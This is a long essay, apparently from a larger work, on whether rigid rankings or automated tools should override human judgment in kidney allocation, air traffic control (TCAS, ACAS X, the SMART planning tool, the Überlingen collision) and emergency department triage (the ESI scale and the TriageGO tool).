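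The UK already has a similar fast-track scheme, which offers a kidney to every transplant center after a few refusals related to the organ. But the UK has 12 centers for this purpose and the United States has more than 200, so the designers of an American version would have to choose how many to approach at once. At present, American organizations often make an "open offer", which lets a single hospital give the kidney to any of its patients. This is quick, but Ashlagi and Roth worry that favored patients may benefit.

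Federal officials have slowly moved in the same direction. In February 2025 HRSA ordered the network to deal with out-of-sequence allocation. The compliance plan from OPTN (2025) that March covered better refusal codes, rules for offering an organ to several candidates together, more openness about experiments with faster placement, and a standard definition of an offer, which the system had lacked.

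In May the kidney committee discussed when a kidney should count as hard to place. One proposed trigger was six hours on ice (OPTN, 2025). In August HHS opened a public dashboard that shows apparent departures from the ranking by organization and date. HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool* presents it as a way for patients and researchers to help spot problems. That month The Alliance passed on a reminder that no exceptions for faster placement were then in force. In September the network's executive committee recommended keeping the legal basis for such exceptions until the end of 2026 to allow pilots. Each pilot would need a time limit, the board's approval and a published protocol (OPTN, 2025).

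By January 2026 the working group had drafted a standard pathway for hard-to-place kidneys. Once a kidney entered the pathway, several hospitals could consider it at the same time instead of one after another, but the final choice would still follow the match run (OPTN, 2026), which keeps the public's order of priority. Offers would go through the computer system with a time stamp, making it much easier to detect when a yes had been changed to a no.

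The changes were still unfinished late in the year. At the April board meeting (OPTN, 2026), the working group reported that departures from the ranking had continued to fall, but several parts of the plan were paused or waiting for new computer systems. According to the August agenda (OPTN, 2026), the board was preparing to vote on sending the offer policy out for public comment in September, so a year and a half after the federal order, the main restraint on skipping people was the risk of being noticed.

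### An error inside the ranking

Following the ranking works only as well as the ranking itself, and for years race-based estimates of kidney function placed many Black patients too low on it. The equations raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16% to 18%, according to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, so their estimates took longer to fall to 20 mL/min, the level at which waiting time can start before dialysis.

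Suppose two patients, one Black and one white, both had an unadjusted kidney function result of 20. The white patient could start accruing waiting time that day. A 16% increase raised the Black patient's result to 23.2, and it wouldn't reach 20 until the unadjusted figure fell to 17.2. If kidney function declined by 2 a year, that took nearly 17 months, which lost the patient about 1.4 points on the match run. The delay ended sooner if the patient started dialysis, but by then the patient had lost the chance of a transplant before dialysis.

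Following the ranking more closely would not have helped. The computer added up the waiting time correctly, but a procurement organization that kept to the resulting order would still have passed on the error. The case also illustrates the worry that an algorithm repeats the same mistake everywhere, since the adjustment affected Black patients wherever laboratories used it.

The network banned race-based estimates in July 2022, and in January 2023 it began requiring hospitals to restore the waiting time that candidates already on the list had lost. The candidates who received credit by June 2025 regained a total of 51,061 years, according to HealthDay. The average was about 2.4 years each, well above the median of 1.7, so some people had lost far more than the typical patient.

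Khazanchi and colleagues compared monthly transplant rates among 181,314 candidates before and after the policy began, and found that transplants among Black candidates jumped when it took effect. Other things were changing in those years, but few would produce a jump at that moment in only one group, so the policy is the most likely cause.

ConsultantLive emphasizes that the gains have since stalled. Transplant rates among Black candidates fell after the jump, by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month, but they fell at the same pace among other candidates, so the relative improvement seems to have lasted. The credit couldn't help people who had died waiting or who never got onto a list. A proposed class action seeks to hold UNOS responsible for the lost time. In September 2026 UNOS asked the court to let it out of the case, arguing that the network's policy had been "silent" on how hospitals should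 calculate the estimates, as Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports.

The KDPI contained a second race term, which rated kidneys from Black donors as more likely to fail than kidneys from otherwise identical donors. OPTN's *Policies* (2025) dates its removal to October 31, 2024, when the network also dropped hepatitis C from the formula. The change can move a kidney into a different band even though the kidney itself is the same. A Black donor's kidney that used to score 24%, for example, might now score below 20%, which would put candidates with a low EPTS first in line for it. A lower score might also make surgeons less likely to refuse it. Whether surgeons now refuse fewer of these kidneys is a separate question from whether the race term was fair, and answering it would require comparing similar kidneys from before and after the change.

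The correction of the waiting times is probably the best argument in this field for having a ranking. The error was serious and lasted for decades, but because the rule was explicit, the network could work out how much time each patient had lost and give it back. It can't do that for someone who missed a kidney in 2024 because an organization called a friendlier hospital, since that person would first have to learn that it happened.

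### What would settle the question

Ashlagi and Roth want the network to experiment with its policies continually, and the disagreement over hard-to-place kidneys suits an experiment well. The network could define in advance when a kidney qualifies, such as after six hours on ice or a certain number of refusals. A lottery could then assign each qualifying kidney to one of three procedures:

1. The organization continues down the match run one offer at a time.
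2. It offers the kidney to several hospitals at once, and the highest-ranked candidate whose doctors accept gets it.
3. It uses its own judgment, as many organizations did in 2024.

Comparing the share of kidneys transplanted under the first and third procedures would show how many kidneys discretion saves, a number missing from every study so far. Comparing the second and third would show whether people's judgment adds anything that a faster rule doesn't. Researchers would also need to compare who received the kidneys and how long the kidneys lasted. Staff who handle all three procedures on the same night could mix them up, so it might be better to assign whole organizations to each procedure instead of single kidneys. But there are only 55 organizations, and they differ a great deal.

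None of this can work without better records. The system doesn't currently record when organizations make the firm offers that follow a provisional acceptance, and it doesn't record open offers that hospitals turn down. Yu adds that too many refusals are recorded with the reason "Other". The draft definition of an offer would fix some of these problems.

On present evidence, following the list looks better than the kind of departure that had become common by 2024. Those departures favored patients who were already better off, often involved kidneys that weren't obviously hard to place, and became less frequent under scrutiny with no clear rise in wasted kidneys. The evidence against skipping people to place the worst kidneys, most of which go unused, is much weaker. If the third procedure saved several hundred more kidneys a year than the second, defenders of the list would have to say how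 many lost transplants they would accept to keep to its order.

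## Air traffic control: which errors does automation prevent, and which does it cause?

Air traffic control keeps better records than organ allocation, where nobody knows how many kidneys organizations saved by departing from the match run. Radar and flight recorders show what a machine advised, how people responded and how close the aircraft came to each other.

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the organization that coordinates European air traffic, describes three barriers against a collision: planning traffic in advance, keeping aircraft apart, and last-chance warnings to controllers and pilots. Automation tends to have more authority when there is less time to act, though alerts to controllers are an exception.

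| Stage | Time to danger | What the machine does | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow management | Hours | Recommends delays and routes | Traffic managers and airlines |
| Conflict alerts | Usually up to two minutes | Informs | Controllers |
| Collision avoidance on board | About 15 to 35 seconds | Instructs | Pilots |

### Hours ahead: delays and shutdowns

Flow management matches the number of flights to what airports and controllers can handle. In the United States, traffic managers may order a ground stop, which holds flights at their departure airports. According to NBAA, a business aviation association, they usually replace it with a ground delay program if the problem looks likely to last.

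In a delay program, software assigns landing slots in the order of the original schedule. Suppose 60 flights are due in an hour, one a minute, and fog leaves only one slot every two minutes. The tenth flight is 10 minutes late and the sixtieth is an hour late. Airlines helped design this rule in the 1990s. Under the old method, an airline that reported a cancellation could lose the slot, so it had a reason not to report it. Now it can give the slot to another of its own flights. A mistake in these calculations delays people, but a fault in the software can delay hundreds of thousands of them at once.

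On August 28, 2023, NATS, the company that runs most air traffic control in the UK, received a flight plan for an airliner going from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two navigation points with the same code, DVL: Devils Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, about 4,000 nautical miles apart. A program that extracts the UK part of each flight plan looked for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace and matched it to the wrong DVL, so the aircraft appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The program shut down rather than pass doubtful data to controllers. Its backup took over, read the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

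Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, so NATS sharply cut the number of flights. The engineer who could attempt a full restart was on call at home because it was a public holiday, and took about an hour and a half to arrive. Controllers still had radar and radio, and nobody was hurt. But an independent review for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

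Designing the program not to guess was sensible, but it should have set aside the one plan and gone on to the next. The backup was useless because it ran the same software, so it could protect against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program.

An even larger shutdown in the United States involved much simpler equipment. On November 13, 2026, a technician for the contractor L3Harris was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on a fiber line with an unnoticed fault. The fault kept the router from working properly, and the technician forced the change through, which flooded the national network with signals, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the manufacturer says its device worked as configured. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames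 router incompatibility in US ground stop* reports that most departures stopped for about five hours and the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights over three days.

*FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began and that the network was unstable at 17 of the country's 22 en route control centers. All the aircraft landed safely. In KCLU's *Air traffic controllers' union head on the nationwide ground stop* (2026), union president Nick Daniels explains that when a radio frequency cuts in and out, controllers look for a colleague whose frequency still reaches the aircraft. Anyone who wants to automate more of this work has to explain who would find a working frequency when one fails.

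### SMART

Suspicion soon fell on a different system, an AI planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had extended to all 22 centers three days earlier. The FAA ruled it out as a cause. Air Space Intelligence built SMART under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million. The tool began limited operation on September 21, 2026, at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington, three airports serving Washington.

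The tool combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. It predicts where traffic will exceed what the system can handle and suggests changes to schedules and routes, mostly before departure. FAA staff review every suggestion, and managers at local facilities can reject it, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, the developer's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, says traffic managers use the tool to plan the flow of flights, while controllers still keep aircraft apart.

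The controllers' union said it could not judge SMART's effect on its members because it had not been involved in designing, testing or implementing the tool (WWNO, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026). On the day the tool launched, Don Beyer, the Democratic congressman whose district includes Reagan National, objected that the FAA was using his constituents as "guinea pigs" and called for it to suspend the tool. He later had what he called "a good conversation" with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, which eased some of his worries (Graham, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026). But about a week later he helped lead a letter asking the agency to pause, and he wanted feedback from controllers and independent tests first (FedScoop, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*). Other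 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office for an audit.

The FAA instead expanded the tool on November 10, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. On December 1, Bedford told a House subcommittee that validation with airlines was continuing, and that airlines and others had asked to try SMART on more routes. When a congressman pressed him for the benchmarks that would show the tool was ready, Bedford mentioned a safety officer and the tool's separation from controllers' systems, but MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* records no specific benchmark in his reply.

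The published results are limited. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) gives FAA figures that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by November 10, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is 30 hours of flying time in seven weeks, from fewer than four flights a day, a small number but one to be expected from a trial at three airports. The bigger problem is that the figures cover only flights that staff chose to reroute, and don't show how other flights fared or what managers would have done without the tool. The FAA could measure SMART's effect by using it on randomly chosen days and comparing delays, fuel use and controllers' workload with the other days. Randomizing days would work better than randomizing flights, because rerouting one flight changes the traffic around the rest.

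Beyer's warning that the system "holds Americans' lives in its hands" seems exaggerated for a scheduling tool. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* notes that the aim is to cut delays, not to improve safety. But flow management is also meant to keep controllers from being overloaded, and a bad forecast could send too many aircraft to one controller. Controllers would notice this first, which is a good reason to have involved their union.

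The right to reject a suggestion also depends on whether staff can use it without retaliation. A May hearing transcript from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) records an allegation that managers removed an employee who judged conditions unsafe for using an earlier traffic tool. The House Democrats' November letter also raised reports of possible retaliation over SMART. If those reports are true, the staff who review SMART's suggestions are less free to reject them than the FAA's description implies.

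### Minutes ahead: warning the controller

When two aircraft are on converging paths, a ground computer projects their radar tracks forward and highlights the pair on the controller's screen. This short-term conflict alert doesn't propose a solution. The controller may have already told one pilot to turn, or may know that one aircraft will level off, and the computer often lacks that information.

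Many of the alerts are therefore unnecessary. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, analyzed 495 alerts at US control centers and judged 45% of them false. The share ranged from 28% to 58% between centers. The researchers found no evidence that controllers at centers with more false alerts ignored real ones or responded more slowly. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert appeared.

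That is encouraging for alerts that back up a controller who is already paying attention, but it is weaker evidence of how well alerts work when the controller hasn't noticed the conflict, which is when they matter most.

### Thirty seconds: how TCAS works

The last barrier is on the aircraft, and on most airliners it is TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. In 1956 the American scientist John Morrel proposed the idea behind it, which was to measure danger by time instead of distance. A fighter jet five miles away may be seconds from a collision, while a light aircraft at the same distance leaves plenty of time to act. Collisions over the Grand Canyon in 1956, San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 spurred development, and Congress made TCAS compulsory on many aircraft after the third. Earlier prototypes had worked in staged tests, but developers concluded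 that they would raise too many false alarms around busy airports for crews to trust them.

TCAS questions the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply by radio, and works out how far away each one is and how fast the gap is closing. The basic calculation is:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots are 30 seconds from meeting. Between 10,000 and 20,000 feet, TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, would issue a resolution advisory at that point. It gives this warning about 35 seconds ahead at higher altitudes and as little as 15 seconds ahead near the ground. A traffic advisory, which tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft and get ready, normally comes first. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the designers allowed for closing speeds up to 1,200 knots and reliable tracking out to 14 nautical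 miles. At that speed, aircraft cover 14 miles in 42 seconds, which is just enough time for the 35-second warning.

The formula fails when aircraft drift together slowly. If they are a nautical mile apart and closing at 60 knots, the formula puts a collision a minute away, but a slight turn by either could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also uses a minimum distance, which increases with altitude from 0.2 to 1.1 nautical miles. It then applies a similar test to height, and issues an advisory only if the aircraft fail both tests.

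TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent by projecting the result of each. It assumes the pilots start to respond after five seconds and then change height at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. With 30 seconds left, that gains at most 625 feet, or 375 if the crew waits 15 seconds. The target is a vertical gap of 300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude. If both aircraft have the system, the two units exchange messages so that they don't send both crews the same way.

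The straight-line projection also causes unnecessary advisories. If an airliner is 1,500 feet below another and climbing at 3,000 feet a minute, TCAS projects that it will reach the other's height in 30 seconds. Nothing is wrong if its pilots are about to level off 1,000 feet below, but TCAS has no information about their plan. According to FAA training slides, an advisory doesn't necessarily mean that the aircraft nearly collided, or even that they broke the separation rules.

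Carpenter (2004), in *ACAS safety studies*, reviews research that measures the benefit of collision avoidance equipment with a risk ratio, the collision risk with the equipment divided by the risk without it. The ratio can be below 1 even if the equipment causes some collisions. For example, if 100 collisions would happen without TCAS, and it prevents 83 of them but causes 3 new ones, 20 remain and the risk ratio is 0.2. *Airborne collision avoidance system*, a summary of the European rules, says the equipment reduces the overall risk in Europe by a factor of about 5, which is also a ratio of about 0.2. Such figures come mainly from models, since real collisions are too rare to count, and they depend heavily on how the modelers expect pilots to respond.

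Pilots sometimes do the opposite of what TCAS instructs. In an older version, the instruction to climb or descend more gently was "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". *TCAS II version 7.1*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, reports many cases in which pilots climbed or descended faster instead. The designers could prevent this pilot error with clearer wording, and the current version's instruction is "Level off, level off".

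TCAS can also miss a danger. In September 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet flew toward each other at the same altitude over Brazil. Both had TCAS, but the Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew realizing, so neither system could detect the other aircraft. The two collided, and the Boeing crashed, killing all 154 people on board. Close to the ground, TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories, which tell pilots to climb or descend, because a sudden descent could be more dangerous than the other aircraft. When a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National in January 2025, killing 67 people, the jet's crew had received a traffic advisory but was too low to get a resolution advisory.

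### ACAS X: choosing by expected cost

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand, but for its successor, ACAS X, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had a computer work out the best action for each situation. Europe has allowed the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in its airspace since March 2025.

The designers describe an encounter by a few quantities, mainly the difference in height, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, the time until they are close horizontally, and any advisory already in force. They estimate how likely the aircraft are to climb, descend or level off next. They also set costs, with a very high one for a near collision and much lower ones for issuing or changing an advisory. The computer starts from the moment of closest approach and works backward, one step at a time:

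expected cost of an action = its cost now + the average, over what might happen next, of the lowest cost available then

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory a penalty of 10. The other aircraft is climbing toward ours and may or may not level off. If the system issues an advisory now, the chance of a collision is 0.01%, so the expected penalty is 10 + 1 = 11. If it waits five seconds, it can detect whether the other aircraft has leveled off. If so, the penalty is 0. If not, a late advisory leaves a 0.5% chance of a collision, and the expected penalty is 10 + 50 = 60.

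If the other aircraft has a 10% chance of continuing to climb, waiting carries an average penalty of 0.1 × 60 = 6, so the system should wait. At 30%, the penalty for waiting is 18, so the system should issue the advisory at once. The two options have equal penalties at about 18%. Unlike TCAS, which projects one future, this method accounts for several possible futures and for the value of waiting to learn more.

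The computer does this for every combination of height, speed and time in the model and stores the results in a table. In flight, the equipment only has to look up the answer. Its measurements are slightly uncertain, so it averages each action's penalty over several situations the aircraft might be in and picks the action with the lowest average. Simulations have generally shown that ACAS Xa lowers collision risk more than TCAS does and issues fewer unnecessary advisories.

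Someone still has to decide how many unnecessary advisories are worth accepting to prevent one collision. The invented figures above imply 1,000. A similar number for kidney allocation would start a bitter argument, because one group of patients would lose out for another's benefit. On an airliner, the same passengers face the risk of a collision and put up with the sudden climbs, so they have little reason to disagree.

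### Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One was a Tupolev airliner operated by Russia's Bashkirian Airlines with 69 people on board, most of them children on their way to a vacation in Spain. The other was a DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots. Skyguide, a Swiss company, controlled that part of German airspace from Zurich.

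Peter Nielsen was the only controller at work because a colleague was resting, a practice Skyguide's managers had tolerated on night shifts for years. He was covering two workstations and guiding a delayed Airbus toward a nearby airport. Technicians working on the radar system had disabled the conflict alert that would have appeared on his screen. The main telephone line was out of service and the backup was faulty. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw an alert on their own equipment and tried repeatedly to call Zurich, but couldn't get through.

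The German accident investigators reconstructed what happened next:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory on both aircraft |
| 43 | Nielsen notices the conflict and tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | Nielsen, unaware of these advisories, repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
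| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the crew kept descending as the controller had ordered. The aircraft collided at just under 35,000 feet, and all 71 people on board died. An alarm had sounded in the Zurich control room 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody heard it.

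The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. The Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its original altitude when it was hit, so without TCAS on either aircraft, the Boeing would presumably have stayed level and the two would have passed safely. They would also have done so if both crews had followed TCAS.

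In their 2004 report, the investigators blamed the late and unsafe order, the Tupolev crew's decision to follow it, and the rules. International guidance was incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operating manual gave more weight to air traffic control than to TCAS. There had been a clear warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets received the same kind of conflicting instructions and narrowly missed each other. The violent maneuver injured about 100 people.

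In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, clarified that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never maneuver against the advisory. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

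Engineers also changed the equipment. With both aircraft descending, TCAS could in principle have reversed its instructions and directed the Boeing's crew to climb, but it didn't. An FAA booklet lists better reversals among the improvements in version 7.1, for encounters in which one aircraft follows the other up or down. The new rule on obeying advisories was still necessary, because no reversal logic is reliable unless pilots consistently follow its instructions.

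In February 2004, before the investigation was finished, Vitaly Kaloyev, whose wife and two children had died in the collision, stabbed Nielsen to death at his home near Zurich. A Swiss court convicted Kaloyev in 2005, and he was free by the end of 2007. In September 2007 another Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted, all managers, received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth was fined. In 2006 a German court had held Germany liable to the Russian airline because the country had let a foreign company control its airspace without a proper legal basis.

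### Why pilots obey a machine

Since Überlingen, the rule has been that pilots delegate the decision to the collision-avoidance system, even when they fly the maneuver by hand. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot flies it unless the crew takes over. The objections to algorithms in earlier sections may help explain why hardly anyone campaigns for the right to a human decision here.

Nobody on either aircraft would benefit from a hearing, even if there were time for one. A needless collision-avoidance advisory usually changes an aircraft's altitude by a few hundred feet and is briefly unpleasant. The pilots who carry out the instruction are also on board, so Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's worry about judges who can never be judged has little force here.

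TCAS also measures the other aircraft's position directly and coordinates with that aircraft's equipment, which even a better human controller couldn't do. A controller sees a radar picture that may be several seconds old and has to speak to each crew in turn. If crews could choose which advisories to obey, TCAS's coordination would fail, because each crew's safest move depends on what the other does. Weizenbaum's case for human judgment is weakest when two people have to make opposite choices within seconds and can't talk to each other.

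None of this necessarily applies to a controller's ordinary work. TCAS acts rarely, for less than a minute, and deals with one narrow problem, while a controller continuously plans the paths of a dozen or more aircraft, handles storms and emergencies, and chooses which flight to slow down.

### What would justify automated separation

The FAA is short of thousands of fully qualified controllers, and many of its current controllers work mandatory overtime. A program that kept aircraft apart wouldn't get tired or need breaks, so it deserves a serious test.

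Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a digital copy of part of UK airspace in which AI agents direct simulated aircraft. The researchers test the agents on simulator exercises based on those that trainee controllers must pass, and instructors assess the results. This is better than just counting conflicts, because an agent could avoid every conflict by delaying everyone or by giving more instructions than pilots could follow. But passing the exercises is weaker evidence of competence for a program than for a trainee, because examiners can assume that a trainee who passes also has common sense about situations the exercises leave out.

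Collisions are too rare for regulators to judge automated separation by counting them. Suppose a regulator wanted to be 95% confident that automated separation would cause no more than one collision in 100 million flight hours. It would need about 300 million flight hours without a collision, because at exactly that rate the chance of seeing none in that time is e^−3, or about 5%. The world's airlines together would take several years to fly that much.

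Regulators would have to rely on more frequent events, such as aircraft getting closer than the minimum distance. A program could first run alongside real controllers, receiving live data but giving no instructions. This would reveal obviously bad decisions, but once the program would have turned an aircraft and the controller didn't, the real traffic no longer shows what the program's choice would have led to. Medical data on patients who never had a test have the same weakness. Simulation is therefore needed to estimate the effects of the program's choices, and it must include rare cases, such as a pilot who mishears an instruction or a transponder that stops working.

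The program should meet the standard without relying on TCAS. Otherwise, the designers of each system could do less careful work and rely on the other. International procedures already require controllers to separate aircraft as if none carried TCAS.

The hardest thing to show would be that automation can fail safely. In November 2026, controllers could handle thousands of airborne flights on failing equipment because they had been directing the traffic all day and its volume was already manageable for people. If automation let twice as many aircraft into the same airspace, no controller could take over when the system stopped. An airspace that busy would need a second automatic system that worked by a different method, so that a flight plan like the one from Los Angeles couldn't stop both.

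## Emergency triage: does better prediction mean fewer patients missed?

Radar records when two aircraft get too close, but triage mistakes often go unrecorded. A patient whom a nurse gives too low a priority may wait three hours, get treatment and recover without anyone asking whether the wait was a mistake. To find out whether software misses fewer patients than nurses do, researchers must first define a miss, and the definition depends on the triage scale the nurse uses.

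### Four questions, five levels

In the United States that scale is nearly always the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. Two emergency doctors developed it in 1998, and according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of the country's emergency departments use it. The nurse works through four questions in order:

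1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention immediately, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient is level 1.
2. Is the patient likely to deteriorate, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is level 2.
3. How many kinds of resources will doctors need before they can decide where the patient goes next? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5.
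4. Are the vital signs outside the normal range? For an adult, that means a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation below 92%. If so, the nurse reconsiders the level and may move the patient up.

Two different blood tests count as one resource, because both are laboratory work. A blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Examinations and prescriptions do not count.

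One of the handbook's example patients is a 57-year-old who has been coughing for days and had a fever the night before. The answer to the first two questions is no, because the patient doesn't need rescuing or look likely to collapse. Blood tests and a chest X-ray would count as two resources, which gives level 3. The nurse then checks the vital signs and finds a temperature of 38.5°C, a heart rate of 100, 26 breaths a minute and an oxygen saturation of 90%. The breathing is too fast and the oxygen too low, so the nurse should move the patient up to level 2.

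The printed scale leaves a great deal to the nurse's judgment, including at the last step. A 34-year-old with abdominal pain and vomiting has a heart rate of 102, just over the limit, but her other signs are normal and the handbook keeps her at level 3. A 28-year-old with abdominal pain, whose last period was eight weeks ago, has a heart rate of 120 and low blood pressure. She belongs at level 2 because she may be bleeding internally from a ruptured pregnancy outside the womb.

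Levels 1 and 2 of the triage scale measure danger, while levels 3 to 5 mostly measure how much work the patient will require. Nurses also don't always apply the scale as written. The handbook warns that colleagues sometimes press a triage nurse to rate a patient as less urgent because the department is full, and the 2023 edition dropped some wording that had encouraged nurses to consider free beds instead of the patient's condition.

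### How often nurses get the level wrong

The largest study of the scale's errors covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, defined the correct level by what happened to the patient afterward. A level 3 patient who later needed a ventilator, for example, counted as undertriaged, and one who used fewer than two resources counted as overtriaged. By these definitions, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%.

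A low undertriage rate can still mean that nurses miss a large share of critically ill patients, because those patients are rare. The rate here was 3.3% of all visits, and the researchers considered only about a third of those cases, or 1.1% of all visits, clinically meaningful. If 30 of 1,000 arrivals are critically ill and nurses miss 10 of them, those 10 are 1% of all patients but 33% of the critically ill. The real figures were close to this. Nurses gave level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who needed a critical intervention, and the rest went into the middle or bottom of the queue. Nurses gave level 4 to some stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs.

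Nurses did better with the patients who needed life-saving treatment within an hour of arrival. They put 14.1% of these patients at level 3 or a less urgent level. They put another 46.8% at level 2 instead of level 1, a much less dangerous error.

This measure is harsh because it compares nurses' decisions with what each patient turned out to need, which nurses could not know exactly at triage. Some patients were stable then and got worse later, and no triage method could have caught all of them. The measure may also be too lenient in another way. A patient assigned level 3 goes where doctors can easily order tests, and may get two partly because of that level. The nurse's decision then counts as correct, even though it helped bring about the tests that confirm it. The measure probably misses some overtriage for this reason.

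Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than white patients after adjustment for other factors, and Black men had a 41% higher risk than white women. Undertriage also varied threefold between hospitals, even though they all used the same scale. Sax and colleagues didn't measure whether undertriage harmed patients.

Many level 3 patients who should have been at level 2 needed an injection of concentrated sugar for dangerously low blood sugar, and more than half of those were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug. An on-screen note reading "takes insulin" might help nurses catch a good number of them, and a hospital could add one without machine learning. Vendors of more elaborate tools ought to compare them with that note as well as with unaided nurses.

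### From vital signs to a suggested level

TriageGO, a tool developed at Johns Hopkins University and sold by the medical device company Radiometer, is one of the more elaborate ones. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how it works. The nurse enters what nurses normally enter: age, sex, how the patient arrived, five vital signs and the main complaint. The tool also uses the patient's existing medical problems. It has learned from past visits to the same hospital how these facts, alone and in combination, go with what happened next, and it estimates three risks for the new patient:

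- critical care, meaning death in the hospital or admission to intensive care;
- emergency surgery, meaning an operation within 12 hours of the decision about where the patient goes next;
- admission to the hospital.

If a patient's risk of needing critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, the tool suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the chance of admission to choose among levels 3, 4 and 5. The suggestion appears within seconds, with a short explanation of which facts mattered most, and the nurse can accept it or enter a different level.

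In an example with invented numbers, the tool might estimate that the 57-year-old with the cough has a 6% risk of critical care, a risk of surgery close to zero and a 55% chance of admission. If the hospital has set its threshold for level 2 at 5%, the tool suggests level 2, as the handbook does. At a threshold of 8%, it would suggest level 3. The patient and the forecast are the same in both cases, but the suggested level changes because the thresholds reflect different decisions about how many false alarms to accept.

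The tool's main advantage over the printed scale is that it can use the exact value of each measurement. The scale counts both 21 and 40 breaths a minute as "more than 20", so the nurse has to judge how much worse 40 is. The tool can treat them differently, and can also treat 26 breaths a minute differently in a 25-year-old and an 85-year-old. Its main disadvantage is that it can't detect visible signs such as gray skin and sweating.

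The outcomes the tool predicts can also be a poor measure of urgency. A person with a severe allergic reaction needs an injection within minutes but may go home the same day. The handbook gives this as a reason to judge urgency separately from admission, and low blood sugar and drug overdoses are similar. A model trained to predict death, intensive care, surgery and admission would rate such patients as low risk, because they usually get treated in time and recover. Many of the patients missed in California had low blood sugar, so a tool could predict those outcomes very well and still do little to prevent one of the most common mistakes.

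### Three departments in Connecticut

Three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Taylor and colleagues compared the 180 days before its introduction at each site with the 180 days after. Levin and colleagues used the same visits to work out the financial effects.

| | Before | After |
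|---|---|---|
| Patients at levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients at levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |
| Visits | 81,464 | 89,259 |

After adjusting for other changes, the researchers attribute about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. This is plausible because nurses tend to put patients they are unsure about at level 3, where waits are longest, and the tool helped them pick out people who could go to a fast-track area and leave sooner.

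These results measure speed, mostly for patients who weren't very sick. About 10,500 more patients went to levels 4 and 5 than would have gone there at the old rate. If one in 200 of them was actually in danger, about 50 people were given too low a priority. If none was, the department got faster without misplacing any of them. We can't tell which happened from the shorter stays or from the number of patients at levels 1 and 2. That number hardly changed, but the tool could have replaced some patients who didn't belong in that group with patients who did, or the reverse.

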